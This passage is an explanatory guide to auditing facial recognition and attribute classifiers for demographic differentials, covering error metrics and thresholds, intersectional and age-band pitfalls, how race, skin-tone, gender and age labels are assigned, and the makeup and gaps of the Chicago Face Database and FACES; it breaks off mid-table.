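# Testing facial analysis systems for fairness across race, gender and age

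## What facial analysis systems do and how an audit counts their errors

A facial analysis system is software that analyzes images of faces, for example to estimate a person's age or judge whether two photographs show the same person. Phones, banks, airports, shops and police forces use these systems. Many of the systems make more errors on some groups of people than on others. A demographic audit measures that difference. The auditor runs a system on photographs labeled by race, gender, age or another attribute, and counts the errors for each group.

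According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic face recognition system about fifty years ago for a doctoral thesis, and neural networks came to dominate the field only in the mid-2010s. Researchers have reported accuracy gaps by race, gender and age for more than thirty years. Gender Shades, an influential audit of software that guesses gender, appeared in 2018. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face matching algorithms from 99 developers.

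### Four tasks

Face detection finds the faces in an image. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around a face and focuses on it. Detection also comes first in every other task, so a face that the detector misses never reaches the later stages. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested commercial and academic detectors on degraded photographs. They generally found more errors on people who were older, darker-skinned or masculine-presenting, and on dimly lit photographs. (The gender result is worth remembering, because in matching tests women usually have the higher error rates.)

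An attribute classifier assigns a face a gender, an age, a race or an expression without identifying the person. A shop might use one to estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. The classifier works from a single photograph. If its output is a category, the developer has chosen the possible categories in advance, so a classifier with the categories "happy" and "sad" will return one of those two.

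Verification, or one-to-one (1:1) matching, checks whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it for face unlock, and passport gates use it to compare a traveller with the photograph in the passport.

Identification, or one-to-many (1:N) matching, searches a stored collection of photographs (the gallery) for the face in one photograph (the probe). When police search custody photographs for a face from a security camera, the camera image is the probe and the custody photographs are the gallery. An airline can use the same technique to board passengers without checking a document.

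People confuse these tasks. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the full account of the NIST tests, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that critics were citing audits of gender classifiers as evidence about face matching, although the two kinds of software work differently. A gap in one task is a good reason to look for a gap in another, but it doesn't show that one exists. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Grother and colleagues used "face analysis" for any algorithm that takes in face images, while Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, uses "analysis" only for questions other than who is in the picture.

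### From two photographs to a score

Verification and identification both use a matcher, which first locates and aligns the face in each of two photographs. A neural network then converts each face into a template, a list of numbers meant to capture what distinguishes that face from others regardless of lighting or pose. The matcher compares the two templates and returns one number, the similarity score.

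Developers train the network on large sets of labelled photographs. In the simplest version, as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, training adjusts the network's parameters, typically tens of millions of them, to raise the score when two photographs show the same person and lower it when they show different people. The network can then produce templates for people who were not in the training photographs, which is why a new phone can recognize its owner.

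Developers choose their own scales for the score, which is not a probability. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Grother gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118, both strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC failed to match the pictures, although its score of 0.562 was higher than Paravision's.

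The system reports a match when a pair's similarity score is at or above a threshold, which the system's owner normally chooses. The choice trades off two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

Suppose an auditor has ten pairs of photographs that each show one person twice, and ten pairs that each show two different people. The matcher returns these (invented) scores:

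- Same person: 0.89, 0.87, 0.85, 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41
- Different people: 0.68, 0.52, 0.44, 0.37, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.05

With the threshold at 0.60, two same-person pairs fall short and one different-person pair gets through. Other thresholds give other mixtures:

| Threshold | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
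| 0.70 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

No threshold gets rid of both errors here, because the two sets of scores overlap. Only a better matcher or better photographs would separate the two sets.

Real systems work at much lower rates. Apple claims a false match rate (FMR) of about one in a million for Face ID, its phone-unlocking system. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, as of March 2026, the best algorithm tested on police mugshots missed about one in 500 pairs of photos of the same person with its threshold set for the same FMR.

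A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software shows how much the threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that the software had matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, when the documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU replied that a system this inaccurate at its default setting, with so little guidance for users, was dangerous. Both had a point, because a count of false matches means little without the threshold that produced it, and the default threshold is part of the product.

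### Counting errors in a search

Identification uses a separate pair of rates because each search compares one face with the whole gallery. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return someone above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that return the right person. Suppose an auditor runs 50 searches for people in the gallery and 50 for people who are not. If 45 of the first group return the right person, the TPIR is 90%. If 2 of the second group return anyone, the FPIR is 4%.

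The size of the gallery matters a great deal. A matcher that compares the probe with each of $N$ stored photographs has $N$ chances to make a false match. If those chances were independent and equally likely, the result would be

$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N.$$

With an FMR of 1 in 100,000, a gallery of 1,000 photographs gives an FPIR of about 1%, and a gallery of 100,000 gives about 63%. But some identification algorithms use more sophisticated methods than $N$ separate comparisons. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the formula does not apply to those algorithms, and testers have to measure their demographic effects in actual searches.

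Investigators sometimes drop the threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. Every search then returns candidates, so the FPIR is always 100%. Grother and colleagues point out that differences between groups in the algorithm's false positives no longer matter in that mode, and that the result depends on how well the human reviewer handles the list.

Published error rates don't always use the same denominator. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true. The other ten, about 0.5% of alerts, were false. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which implies a denominator of about three million scanned faces. Neither figure measures how many wanted people walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

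### One system, one setting, separate counts

To compare groups, an auditor uses the same system and settings throughout and computes each error rate separately for each group. A difference in an error rate between groups under the same test conditions is a demographic differential. NIST prefers this term to "bias", which has different meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering.

Keeping the threshold the same is where many published studies go wrong. Suppose the twenty invented pairs above are group A, and every score in group B is 0.10 higher, for same-person and different-person pairs alike.

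| | FNMR | FMR | Accuracy over 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 0.60 | 20% | 10% | 85% |
| Group B, threshold 0.60 | 10% | 20% | 85% |
| Group B, threshold 0.70 | 20% | 10% | 85% |

At the shared threshold of 0.60, group B has twice the false matches and half the misses, but accuracy is identical. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would find no differential, and one who looked only at FNMR would conclude that the system works better for group B. Giving group B its own threshold of 0.70 removes the whole difference in the audit, but the difference would remain in use because a working system usually can't change its threshold to suit the person in the photograph.

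Grother and colleagues criticised academic studies in 2019 for letting the threshold vary between groups. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, now specifies how to measure and report differences between groups, yet most papers still give per-group accuracy at group-specific thresholds, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026).

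The FMR also depends on which pairs of faces the tester chooses. A young man and an elderly woman are easy to tell apart, so a test full of such pairs will produce a misleadingly low FMR. In its ongoing tests of false matches, NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall FMR of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000.

An auditor also needs a rule for photographs that the software cannot process. In verification, Grother and colleagues gave any comparison involving such a photograph a score of zero, which counts as a miss if the pair shows the same person and as a correct rejection if it shows two different people. A group whose photographs often fail will therefore have a higher FNMR and a lower FMR, but the lower FMR is not evidence that the matcher works well.

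### How an average can hide a group

Suppose an attribute classifier processes 10,000 photographs and gets 9,900 of them right, for an accuracy of 99%. The numbers are again invented.

| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, under 65 | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |
| White, 65 and over | 1,800 | 18 | 1.0% |
| Black, under 65 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Black, 65 and over | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
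| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

Older Black people account for 2% of the photographs and 40% of the errors, but splitting the results by one attribute at a time doesn't reveal this. The error rates by race are 0.6% for White people and 2.4% for Black people, and by age they are 0.5% under 65 and 2.9% from 65 up. An auditor with only those four figures would report modest differences by race and age, and miss that the classifier gets one in five older Black people wrong. To find this, the auditor has to report error rates for intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes at once. The same problem occurs in real systems. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers a test of a UK police search system and gives an FPIR of 5.5% for Black subjects. That figure combines 0.4% for Black men with 9.9% for Black women.

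The 99% also depends on who is in the test. With 2,500 photographs from each of the four groups and the same error rates, the classifier would score about 94.5%. If the test had included only ten older Black people, the classifier would have had roughly a one in nine chance of making no errors on them.

Differences in errors are harder to notice when results are given as success rates. Grother and colleagues prefer to report misses, partly because readers stop perceiving differences between numbers close to 100. A fall in the true positive identification rate (TPIR) from 98.5% to 97% doubles the misses, from 1.5% to 3%, but looks small.

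### The decisions an auditor takes

Anyone planning an audit has to settle six things, roughly in this order.

1. The task. This includes the stage at which an error arises, since a bad camera or a missed detection can look like a fault in the matcher.
2. The groups to compare, and who assigns people to them. Race, skin tone and country of birth are different labels and can give different answers.
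3. The photographs. There must be enough of them in every intersectional group, and they should resemble the ones the system will meet in use. If one group's photographs are darker or blurrier, the audit will partly measure the photography.
4. The threshold, which should be the one the system's owner uses, or something close to it. An attribute classifier may not have one that the auditor can set.
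5. The metric. For a matcher that means both kinds of error for every group; a summary fairness metric, which boils the group rates down to one number, can come on top.
6. The interpretation, which depends on the use. A false non-match on a phone usually costs the owner a second attempt. In a search for visa fraud, a missed match helps the applicant who is cheating, while a false match can lead to an accusation, detention or deportation. A group with a high FNMR is therefore at a disadvantage when unlocking phones and, if its members also go unmatched in the fraud search, at an advantage there.

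## Deciding which groups to compare: labels for race, skin tone, gender and age

The same face can get different labels. A man who calls himself Black on a form might look light brown to an annotator, and a skin-tone sensor might give him the same reading as a tanned White man. An auditor's choice of label determines which group he is placed in, and may change the performance gaps the auditor finds between groups.

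### Where a label comes from

The most direct method is to ask the person in the photograph. A self-reported label for race or gender records how the person identifies, and a self-reported age is a fact the person knows. But contacting everyone in the dataset is expensive. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) add in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that datasets with self-reported labels tend to contain clean pictures rather than everyday ones.

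Most race labels in computer vision come from annotators who look at a photograph and pick a category. Such a label records how the face looks to that annotator in that picture. Annotators may use other clues too. In *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), annotators judged the gender of parliamentarians from names and titles such as Mr or Ms as well as from appearance.

Official records can contain race labels that people chose for themselves or that someone else assigned, so an auditor who uses these records needs to know which kind they contain. In a set of US mugshots that NIST distributes, someone other than the person photographed assigned the race, while candidates in Brazil's electoral records declare their own.

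Country of birth often stands in for race because immigration records usually include country of birth but not race. NIST's tests of false matches, for example, group people by region of birth. The accuracy of this proxy varies by country. Buolamwini and Gebru classed every Senegalese and Rwandan parliamentarian in their set as darker-skinned, but only 79% of the South Africans, so using South Africa as a proxy for dark skin would mislabel about one in five of its parliamentarians in the set. The choice of countries can also leave out a population. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that an earlier NIST study of gender classifiers had used ten locations, none in Africa or the Caribbean.

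Finally, a classifier can predict the label. This takes little work, even for millions of photographs, but the classifier has learned from people's annotations and will reproduce their labeling habits. Schumann and colleagues also warn that faces the detector misses will have no label, which can shrink the groups the audit is meant to study.

### Skin tone: a sunburn scale, a colour chart and a sensor

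Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because people within one racial category vary widely in appearance, and the categories change between countries and over time. They also expected skin type to affect how well the software worked, since default camera settings favour lighter skin and a badly exposed face is harder to analyze.

Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin by how it reacts to the sun. Type I, for example, always burns and never tans. The first version, from 1975, had four types and helped doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating white patients. Types V and VI, for darker skin, followed in 1988. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the scale still leans towards light skin, since three of its six types apply to people perceived as White. They merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into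 "darker".

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, argue that auditors should not use the scale at all. A doctor arrives at a Fitzpatrick type by asking about burning and tanning, and an annotator with a photograph can't ask. Whatever the annotator writes down is a six-step rating of something, but not a Fitzpatrick type. Even the proper question predicts skin tone poorly. Howard and colleagues put it to 345 volunteers and measured their skin with a sensor. Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in lightness, while self-reported race accounted for 72%. (All the volunteers were Black or White, which probably makes race look like a better predictor than it would be in a more mixed population.)

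The Monk scale, by Ellis Monk of Harvard University, is a chart of ten colours from light to dark. The annotator picks the colour nearest to the person's skin, without asking about sunburn. The scale covers dark skin in more detail than the Fitzpatrick scale. However, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) found in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* that its lighter colours match real skin poorly. They used 2,517 sensor readings to build their own ten-step scale, which matched the measured colours more closely.

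These studies measure skin colour with a colorimeter, a hand-held device that lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps and records the colour. The most important measurement here is lightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Room lighting and camera settings don't affect the reading, but the person has to be present.

Software can also calculate lightness from the pixels of a photograph. Howard and colleagues tried this with pictures taken by various cameras on various days, all in the same office lighting. The readings for a single person spanned 38 or 39 units on average, about three times the 13-unit difference between the averages for Black and White volunteers. Their correlation with the sensor's readings was 0.45. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers used one camera and corrected each picture against a neutral grey background. So a photograph can replace the sensor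 if it was taken in a well-controlled studio, but not if it comes from the web.

### How far annotators agree

In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) had three people assign Fitzpatrick skin types to nearly 2,000 mugshots of African-American men, in two batches. All three chose the same type for 36% of the pictures in one batch and 31% in the other. Showing them example faces for each type did not improve agreement. Correcting the colours improved it slightly, and each pair of raters then chose types no more than one apart on at least 89% of the pictures.

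Results on the Monk scale are similar. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compared annotators' labels for 1,000 people, 100 for each step. The annotators agreed exactly 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Choosing steps at random would give 10% and 28%, so the annotators clearly saw much the same thing. But a one-step disagreement matters if the auditor then divides the scale into "lighter" and "darker", because the group assigned to people near the dividing line will depend on the annotator.

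Using more annotators improves skin tone labels. Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, collected 25 ratings for each photograph, five each from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. The median rating fell within one step of Monk's own for 18 of 19 people. But ratings differed systematically by region. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India mostly put one person at steps 3 to 5, while those in the United States mostly put the same person at steps 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten annotators for a difficult picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

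Lighting can distort skin tone labels. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step, and Matias and colleagues warn that strong light can make step 10 look like step 3. Human annotators seem to correct for much of this. Cook and colleagues showed 1,523 people photographs of eight faces, each taken with three cameras. One camera made the faces 21.7 units darker than another, but the Monk ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 2.4 units.

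The same experiment found a much larger effect of race. At equal measured lightness, raters placed Black people about two steps darker than White people on both ten-step scales. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this. The experiment used only eight faces, but in a second experiment, in which 1,747 people rated their own skin, White people also chose lighter colours than Black people with the same sensor reading. These results make agreement between annotators harder to interpret. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that annotators agree more when they can see a face than when they see only a patch of skin. They can use the face to judge the lighting, but they can also see the person's race, and some of the extra agreement may be a bias they share.

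Whether those two steps count as an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. Schumann and colleagues want labels that match social perception, and if people see a face as darker because they see it as Black, that is part of social perception. Howard and colleagues want to know how much light the skin reflects toward the camera, so for them such a label is wrong.

An inaccurate label can also lead testers to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated similarity scores that depended on gender, age and skin lightness but not on race, then fitted statistical models to identify which factors mattered. When lightness came from sensor readings, 97% of the models included lightness and 17% included race. When it came from poorly controlled photographs, 29% included lightness and 99.6% included race. Race predicted a person's true lightness better than the noisy photographic measurements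 did, so the fitting procedure selected race instead.

### Race categories do not transfer simply

The Federation of American Scientists says it is unclear whether auditors should compare Black people with White people or dark skin with light skin. Better skin tone labels would not settle this, since people also differ in face shape. The federation adds that Black people in the United States may have a different mix of features from Black people in East Africa.

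The names of racial categories are themselves unreliable. Kotwal and Marcel (2025) note in *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition* that researchers often use "race" and "ethnicity" interchangeably, and that "Asian" often means East Asian only. Khan and Fu (2021) tested in *One Label, One Billion Faces* whether categories with the same name contain similar people across datasets. They took four datasets that all sort faces into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, and trained a classifier on each. One classifier matched 90% of the labels in its own dataset but only 64% in another.

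That could be because the datasets contain different faces, so Khan and Fu split each dataset into three and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers generally agreed with each other more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having far less training data. Khan and Fu concluded that the annotators had followed different rules.

They then gave the four original classifiers small sets of faces from particular ethnic groups and measured agreement between the classifiers on a scale where 1 is complete and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.89 for Gambians, but 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.58 for Ethiopians. These figures are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 faces, but they suggest that "Black" in these datasets means something closer to West African than to African, so a low error rate for that group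 may not carry over to Ethiopians.

Racial categories differ between countries. In Brazil's 2022 census, 45.3% of people were *parda*, 43.5% White and 10.2% Black, with small Indigenous and "yellow" groups. In *UFPR-PEs*, a set of videos of Brazilian politicians, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) leave *parda* untranslated. They explain that "mixed-race" would imply something about ancestry, while the Brazilian category is based on appearance and social perception, and people of the same descent may legitimately choose different categories. American categories don't include *parda*, so an auditor using them would have to drop these people or divide them between Black and White. Either choice could change the measured gap between groups. Electoral quotas and public funding may also influence which category politicians declare for themselves.

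Any scheme that allows only one race per face describes multiracial people poorly. Khan and Fu argue that adding categories will never fully solve this problem. The Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits made for psychologists, has a multiracial extension. An auditor can also let people choose several ancestries, but must then decide whether to count someone who chooses two in both groups, in neither, or in a separate group.

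Auditors still need to use race. People treat others according to the race they perceive, however badly defined the category is, and discrimination law protects racial groups rather than bands of skin lightness. Despite their criticism, Khan and Fu accept that measuring fairness in practice requires groups that exist in the real world. But the evidence shows that an error rate for "Black" or "Asian" faces in one dataset can't be assumed to hold for everyone the label could describe.

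### The case against guessing gender

Many critics of gender labels go further and think that software should not infer gender from faces at all. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial services on people of various genders. According to CU Boulder's account of the study, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), the services were wrong about transgender people more than a third of the time. They were always wrong about non-binary people because no service had a category for them, a problem that more training data would not fix.

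Critics also object to classifying gender from faces at all. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) describes research in which transgender and gender non-conforming people felt that these systems harm them by assigning a gender they had not agreed to. It also argues that European colonization produced the two-gender scheme and erased other genders that Indigenous and non-Western societies recognized.

The argument for using labels is that an auditor can't find out who gets the errors without sorting people into groups. Buolamwini and Gebru called binary gender labels "reductionist" but used them because the products they were testing returned only "male" or "female". With these labels, they found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) similarly trains a binary classifier to study gender bias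 in image collections, but says it does not condone automated gender recognition in practice.

I find that these positions conflict less than they seem to, because grouping people for a test does not require guessing.

The auditor can ask people their gender and accept more than two answers, but some groups can then be too small to analyze. Cook and colleagues asked volunteers their gender, then removed those who had not answered female or male and those who chose "Other" as their race, because there were too few of them. That is a normal statistical decision, but it leaves any errors on those people uncounted.

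### True age, apparent age and age bands

True age is the time between a person's birth and the photograph. Apparent age is how old the person looks, usually according to annotators. An audit of software that checks customers' ages needs true age, because the law on selling alcohol is based on it. If annotators and the software both judge a 16-year-old to be 19, an audit based on apparent age would count that estimate as correct, even though it would lead the shop to sell alcohol to a child. Apparent age is more useful for studying whether visible signs of ageing, such as wrinkles, cause errors.

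To calculate a person's true age in a photograph, the auditor needs the date of birth and the date the photograph was taken. A matching test may involve two ages for one person, since a passport photograph can be years older than the picture taken at the gate.

Auditors then usually group ages into bands, and wide bands can hide a gap. In this invented example, a system makes twice as many errors on Black people as on White people of similar age:

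| Age | White: errors / photographs | Black: errors / photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 60–74 | 4 / 200 (2%) | 18 / 450 (4%) |
| 75 and over | 24 / 300 (8%) | 8 / 50 (16%) |
| 60 and over | 28 / 500 (5.6%) | 26 / 500 (5.2%) |

With a single age band for everyone 60 and over, the system seems to do slightly better on Black people. This is because most of the White people in the band are over 75, an age at which errors are common, while most of the Black people are younger. It happens even when the band contains equal numbers of each group, 500 Black people and 500 White people. Narrower bands prevent it but make the groups smaller, with only 50 photographs of Black people aged 75 and over. The auditor should also choose the bands before seeing any results, since it is easy to find boundaries afterwards that make a gap grow or disappear.

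### Which label for which audit

| Purpose of the audit | Label to prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unequal treatment of a protected group | Self-reported race or gender, in the country's own categories | Matches the groups that people belong to and that the law protects |
| Finding out whether cameras or lighting cause errors | Sensor reading, or a photograph corrected against a grey background | Closest to what the camera receives |
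| Checking how diverse a collection looks to viewers | Median of about ten annotators from several regions | Perception is the thing to measure |
| Testing on very large government collections | Country of birth, plus recorded sex and date of birth | Often the only labels available for everyone |
| Testing an age check | True age on the day of the photograph | The legal limit refers to true age |
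| Estimating roughly who is in a web dataset | Classifier, checked by people on a sample | Cheap, but too error-prone to serve as the truth in an audit |

If the budget allows, it is better to record two labels for each person than one. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* describes FHIBE, which has separate labels for a person's natural skin tone and the tone apparent in the picture, as well as self-reported ancestry, pronouns and age. An auditor can use labels like these to check whether a gap between ancestry groups persists among people of similar skin tone, and whether it appears only in badly lit photographs.

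## Choosing photographs: the Chicago Face Database and FACES

After choosing the groups to compare, the auditor needs photographs of people in each. Testers often use the Chicago Face Database, from the University of Chicago, and FACES, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Psychologists made both collections to show to volunteers in experiments. In a study of stereotypes, for example, volunteers might judge Black and White faces. If the Black faces were also dimly lit or scowling, the psychologist couldn't tell whether the volunteers were reacting to race, lighting or expression. Each team therefore photographed everyone in the same way.

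People who test software later wanted the same uniformity. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of models that link images with text, used the Chicago photographs instead of FairFace, a large set of web photographs. It did so because the people in the Chicago set had stated their own race and gender, and because the FairFace images were visually noisy.

### The Chicago Face Database

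*The Chicago face database* (Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink, 2015) describes the first version, which contains photographs of 158 people aged 18 to 40 who identified as Black or White: 48 Black women, 37 Black men, 37 White women and 36 White men. The team recruited them through a university research laboratory in downtown Chicago, and also looked for amateur actors who could produce convincing expressions.

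Everyone wore the same kind of grey T-shirt and sat in front of a white cloth, at a fixed distance from a camera at eye level, with three lamps pointing at them. They made neutral, happy, threatening and fearful faces, and the team picked the best picture of each. The team then removed earrings, piercings and facial hair in Photoshop, scaled the pictures so that the central features of each face were about the same size, evened out the colour temperature and added a plain white background.

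In August 2015 the team added 439 people, including the first Asian and Latino people, which brought the main set to 597. *The India Face Set* (Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists 197 Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino people. About half are women. An early count in the 2015 paper has between 52 and 108 people in each of the eight groups by race and gender, but it adds up to 605, so some of the numbers must have changed before release. The University of Chicago's official *Chicago Face Database* page gives an age range of 17 to 65. Everyone has a neutral picture, but only some people have the other expressions.

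Two extensions followed. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, added 88 people with multiracial ancestry, 62 women and 26 men. They recruited volunteers aged 18 to 60 around Los Angeles and copied the original shirt, lighting and editing so that researchers could use the old and new pictures together. For the average face, only 10% of raters chose "biracial or multiracial", so an auditor who relied on annotators would have put most of these people in some other group.

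The second extension, from 2021, contains 142 people photographed in Delhi. Volunteers had to be between 18 and 50, and 53 women and 91 men took part, though the final set leaves out two of them. Lakshmi and colleagues explain that the "Asian" people in the main set are mostly US-born with East Asian ancestry, so that set had covered only part of the continent. They followed the Chicago procedure, except that volunteers could keep beards, turbans and signs of marriage, because removing them might have gone against religion or custom. The American pictures have no facial hair, so an auditor who compares Indian men with White men may partly be comparing bearded faces with clean-shaven ones.

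The current version, 3.0, therefore has 827 people.

### What the norming data add

Norming data are ratings and measurements that come with a set of face photographs. For the first 158 Chicago faces, 1,087 raters each looked at 10 or 15 photographs with neutral expressions. They estimated each person's age, chose a race and gender for them, and rated from 1 to 7 how well traits such as attractive, threatening, trustworthy and feminine described their appearance. Research assistants also measured features of each face, including nose width, lip thickness and median skin brightness.

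Researchers can use these numbers to hold some characteristics constant. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026), which presents software for studying snap judgements, used the ratings to control for possible confounds when pairing faces. Similarly, if a classifier misclassifies Black women's gender more often than White women's, an auditor could check whether the gap persists between Black and White women whom raters judged to look the same age.

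The trait ratings are harder to use across groups. Ma and colleagues told raters to compare each person with others of the same race and gender, so a 4 for attractiveness does not mean quite the same for a Black man as for a White woman. Nor did the instruction make the groups equal. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026) found that women's faces had higher attractiveness scores, and rescaled each score within its race-and-gender group:

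$$z_i = \frac{y_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_g},$$

where $y_i$ is the rating of face $i$, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation for that person's group. After this step every group has an average of zero. The scores can still show whether a system does worse on less attractive faces within a group, but they can no longer explain a gap between groups.

The age variable in the main set of the Chicago Face Database is the average of the raters' guesses, so it measures apparent age and is unsuitable for auditing an age check. In version 3.0, the team corrected errors in the ratio of face width to height, so results based on that ratio may differ from those in older papers. An auditor who uses the measurements should report the version.

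Ratings also depend on the raters' background. Americans rated the main set, while both Americans and Indians rated the Delhi pictures. Lakshmi and colleagues found that the two groups differed in how favourably they judged Indian and White faces.

### FACES

Adults tend to recognize faces of their own age more easily, so an experiment that shows only young faces puts older volunteers at a disadvantage. To address this problem in research on ageing, Lindenberger, Ebner and Riediger (2010) created *FACES*, a set of photographs that varies both the age of the face and its expression.

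They hired extras and actors through a model agency and photographed them in a studio in Berlin between December 2005 and May 2006. The paper is explicit about who could take part. A person "needed to be Caucasian" and to have an average look, without a beard, piercings, braces or tattoos on the face or neck. FACES therefore contains only White people, by design. The team photographed 179 people and kept 171:

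| | 19–31 | 39–55 | 69–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 29 | 27 | 29 |
| Men | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Total | 58 | 56 | 57 |

The set is unusually well balanced between men and women, but it has gaps between the age groups. Nobody in it is 32 to 38, 56 to 68, or over 80.

Each person posed six expressions: neutrality, sadness, disgust, fear, anger and happiness. After practising in front of a mirror, they looked at pictures chosen to provoke the emotion, recalled a time when they had felt it, and then followed instructions about which facial muscles to move. The team found no suitable pictures for anger, so people started that expression from memory. For sadness, they also watched a scene from the film *The Champ*. The process produced 150 to 200 photographs per person.

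Trained raters then judged about 23,000 of the pictures, with two raters for each. The team kept a picture only if both raters saw the same single expression and found it very pronounced. It then chose the two most typical pictures of each expression for each person from those, which gives 2,052 images (171 people × 6 expressions × 2 pictures). A system could do well on these pictures but poorly on the fainter expressions people make in ordinary life.

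FACES also has norming data, which auditors can use as a human benchmark. According to its official page, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *A database of facial expressions in younger, middle-aged, and older women*, 154 raters from three age groups judged each person's expression, age, attractiveness and distinctiveness. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, a test of five expression classifiers on FACES, reports that raters picked the intended expression for 85% of young faces but 76% of older ones. Older raters had as much trouble with the older faces as young raters did. So a classifier that is nine points less accurate on older faces than on young ones in this set has about the same age gap as human raters.

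### Who is missing

Together the two collections contain 998 people. The table divides them at 65, the upper age limit of the Chicago database.

| Group | Collection | Ages | 65 and under | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Chicago, main set | 17–65 | 197 | 0 |
| Asian, mostly East Asian | Chicago, main set | 17–65 | 109 | 0 |
| Latino | Chicago, main set | 17–65 | 108 | 0 |
| Multiracial | Chicago, Los Angeles extension | 18–60 | 88 | 0 |
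| Indian | Chicago, Delhi extension | 18–50 | 142 | 0 |
| White | Chicago, main set | 17–65 | 183 | 0 |
| White | FACES | 19–80, with gaps | 114 | 57 |

All 57 people over 65 in the two sets are White, although the other five groups total 644 people. An auditor therefore cannot use either set to test how a system treats older Black women or older Indian men.

The Chicago database also has few middle-aged people, although this isn't apparent from its official age range. All of the first 158 people in it were 40 or younger, and raters put their average age at 26.9. The 88 people in the multiracial group had an average estimated age of 27.4 with a standard deviation of 4.1, so at most four of them can have had an estimated age of 45 or more. An auditor who plans to report on Black or Latino people in their fifties should first count them in the norming file.

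The 684 FACES pictures of people aged 69 to 80 show only 57 people, twelve times each. A system's result on one picture of a person is a good predictor of its results on the others, so the number of pictures makes the sample seem larger than it is. Splitting the group by gender leaves 29 women and 28 men, too few to measure error rates precisely.

Testers commonly use the Chicago database for race and gender and FACES for age, without testing the combination. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to label the race, gender and age of 56,000 faces made by image generators. They first checked the classifier on photographs of real people, using the Chicago database for race and gender, and FACES and two other sets for age. Those checks don't show whether the classifier judges age as reliably for older Black women as for older White women.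 Wei and colleagues also tested every combination on generated faces, but they took the correct answers from the prompts. If a generator draws older Black women in a stereotyped way, those faces may be easier to classify than real ones.

### Why pooling the two sets does not help

It is tempting to put the two collections together, since one has the races and the other has the ages. But neither has any older people who are not White, so the combined set has none either. Pooling also causes trouble in the groups that do have people in them. Suppose an auditor tests a gender classifier on one picture of each person and gets these invented error rates:

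| Collection | Group | People | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
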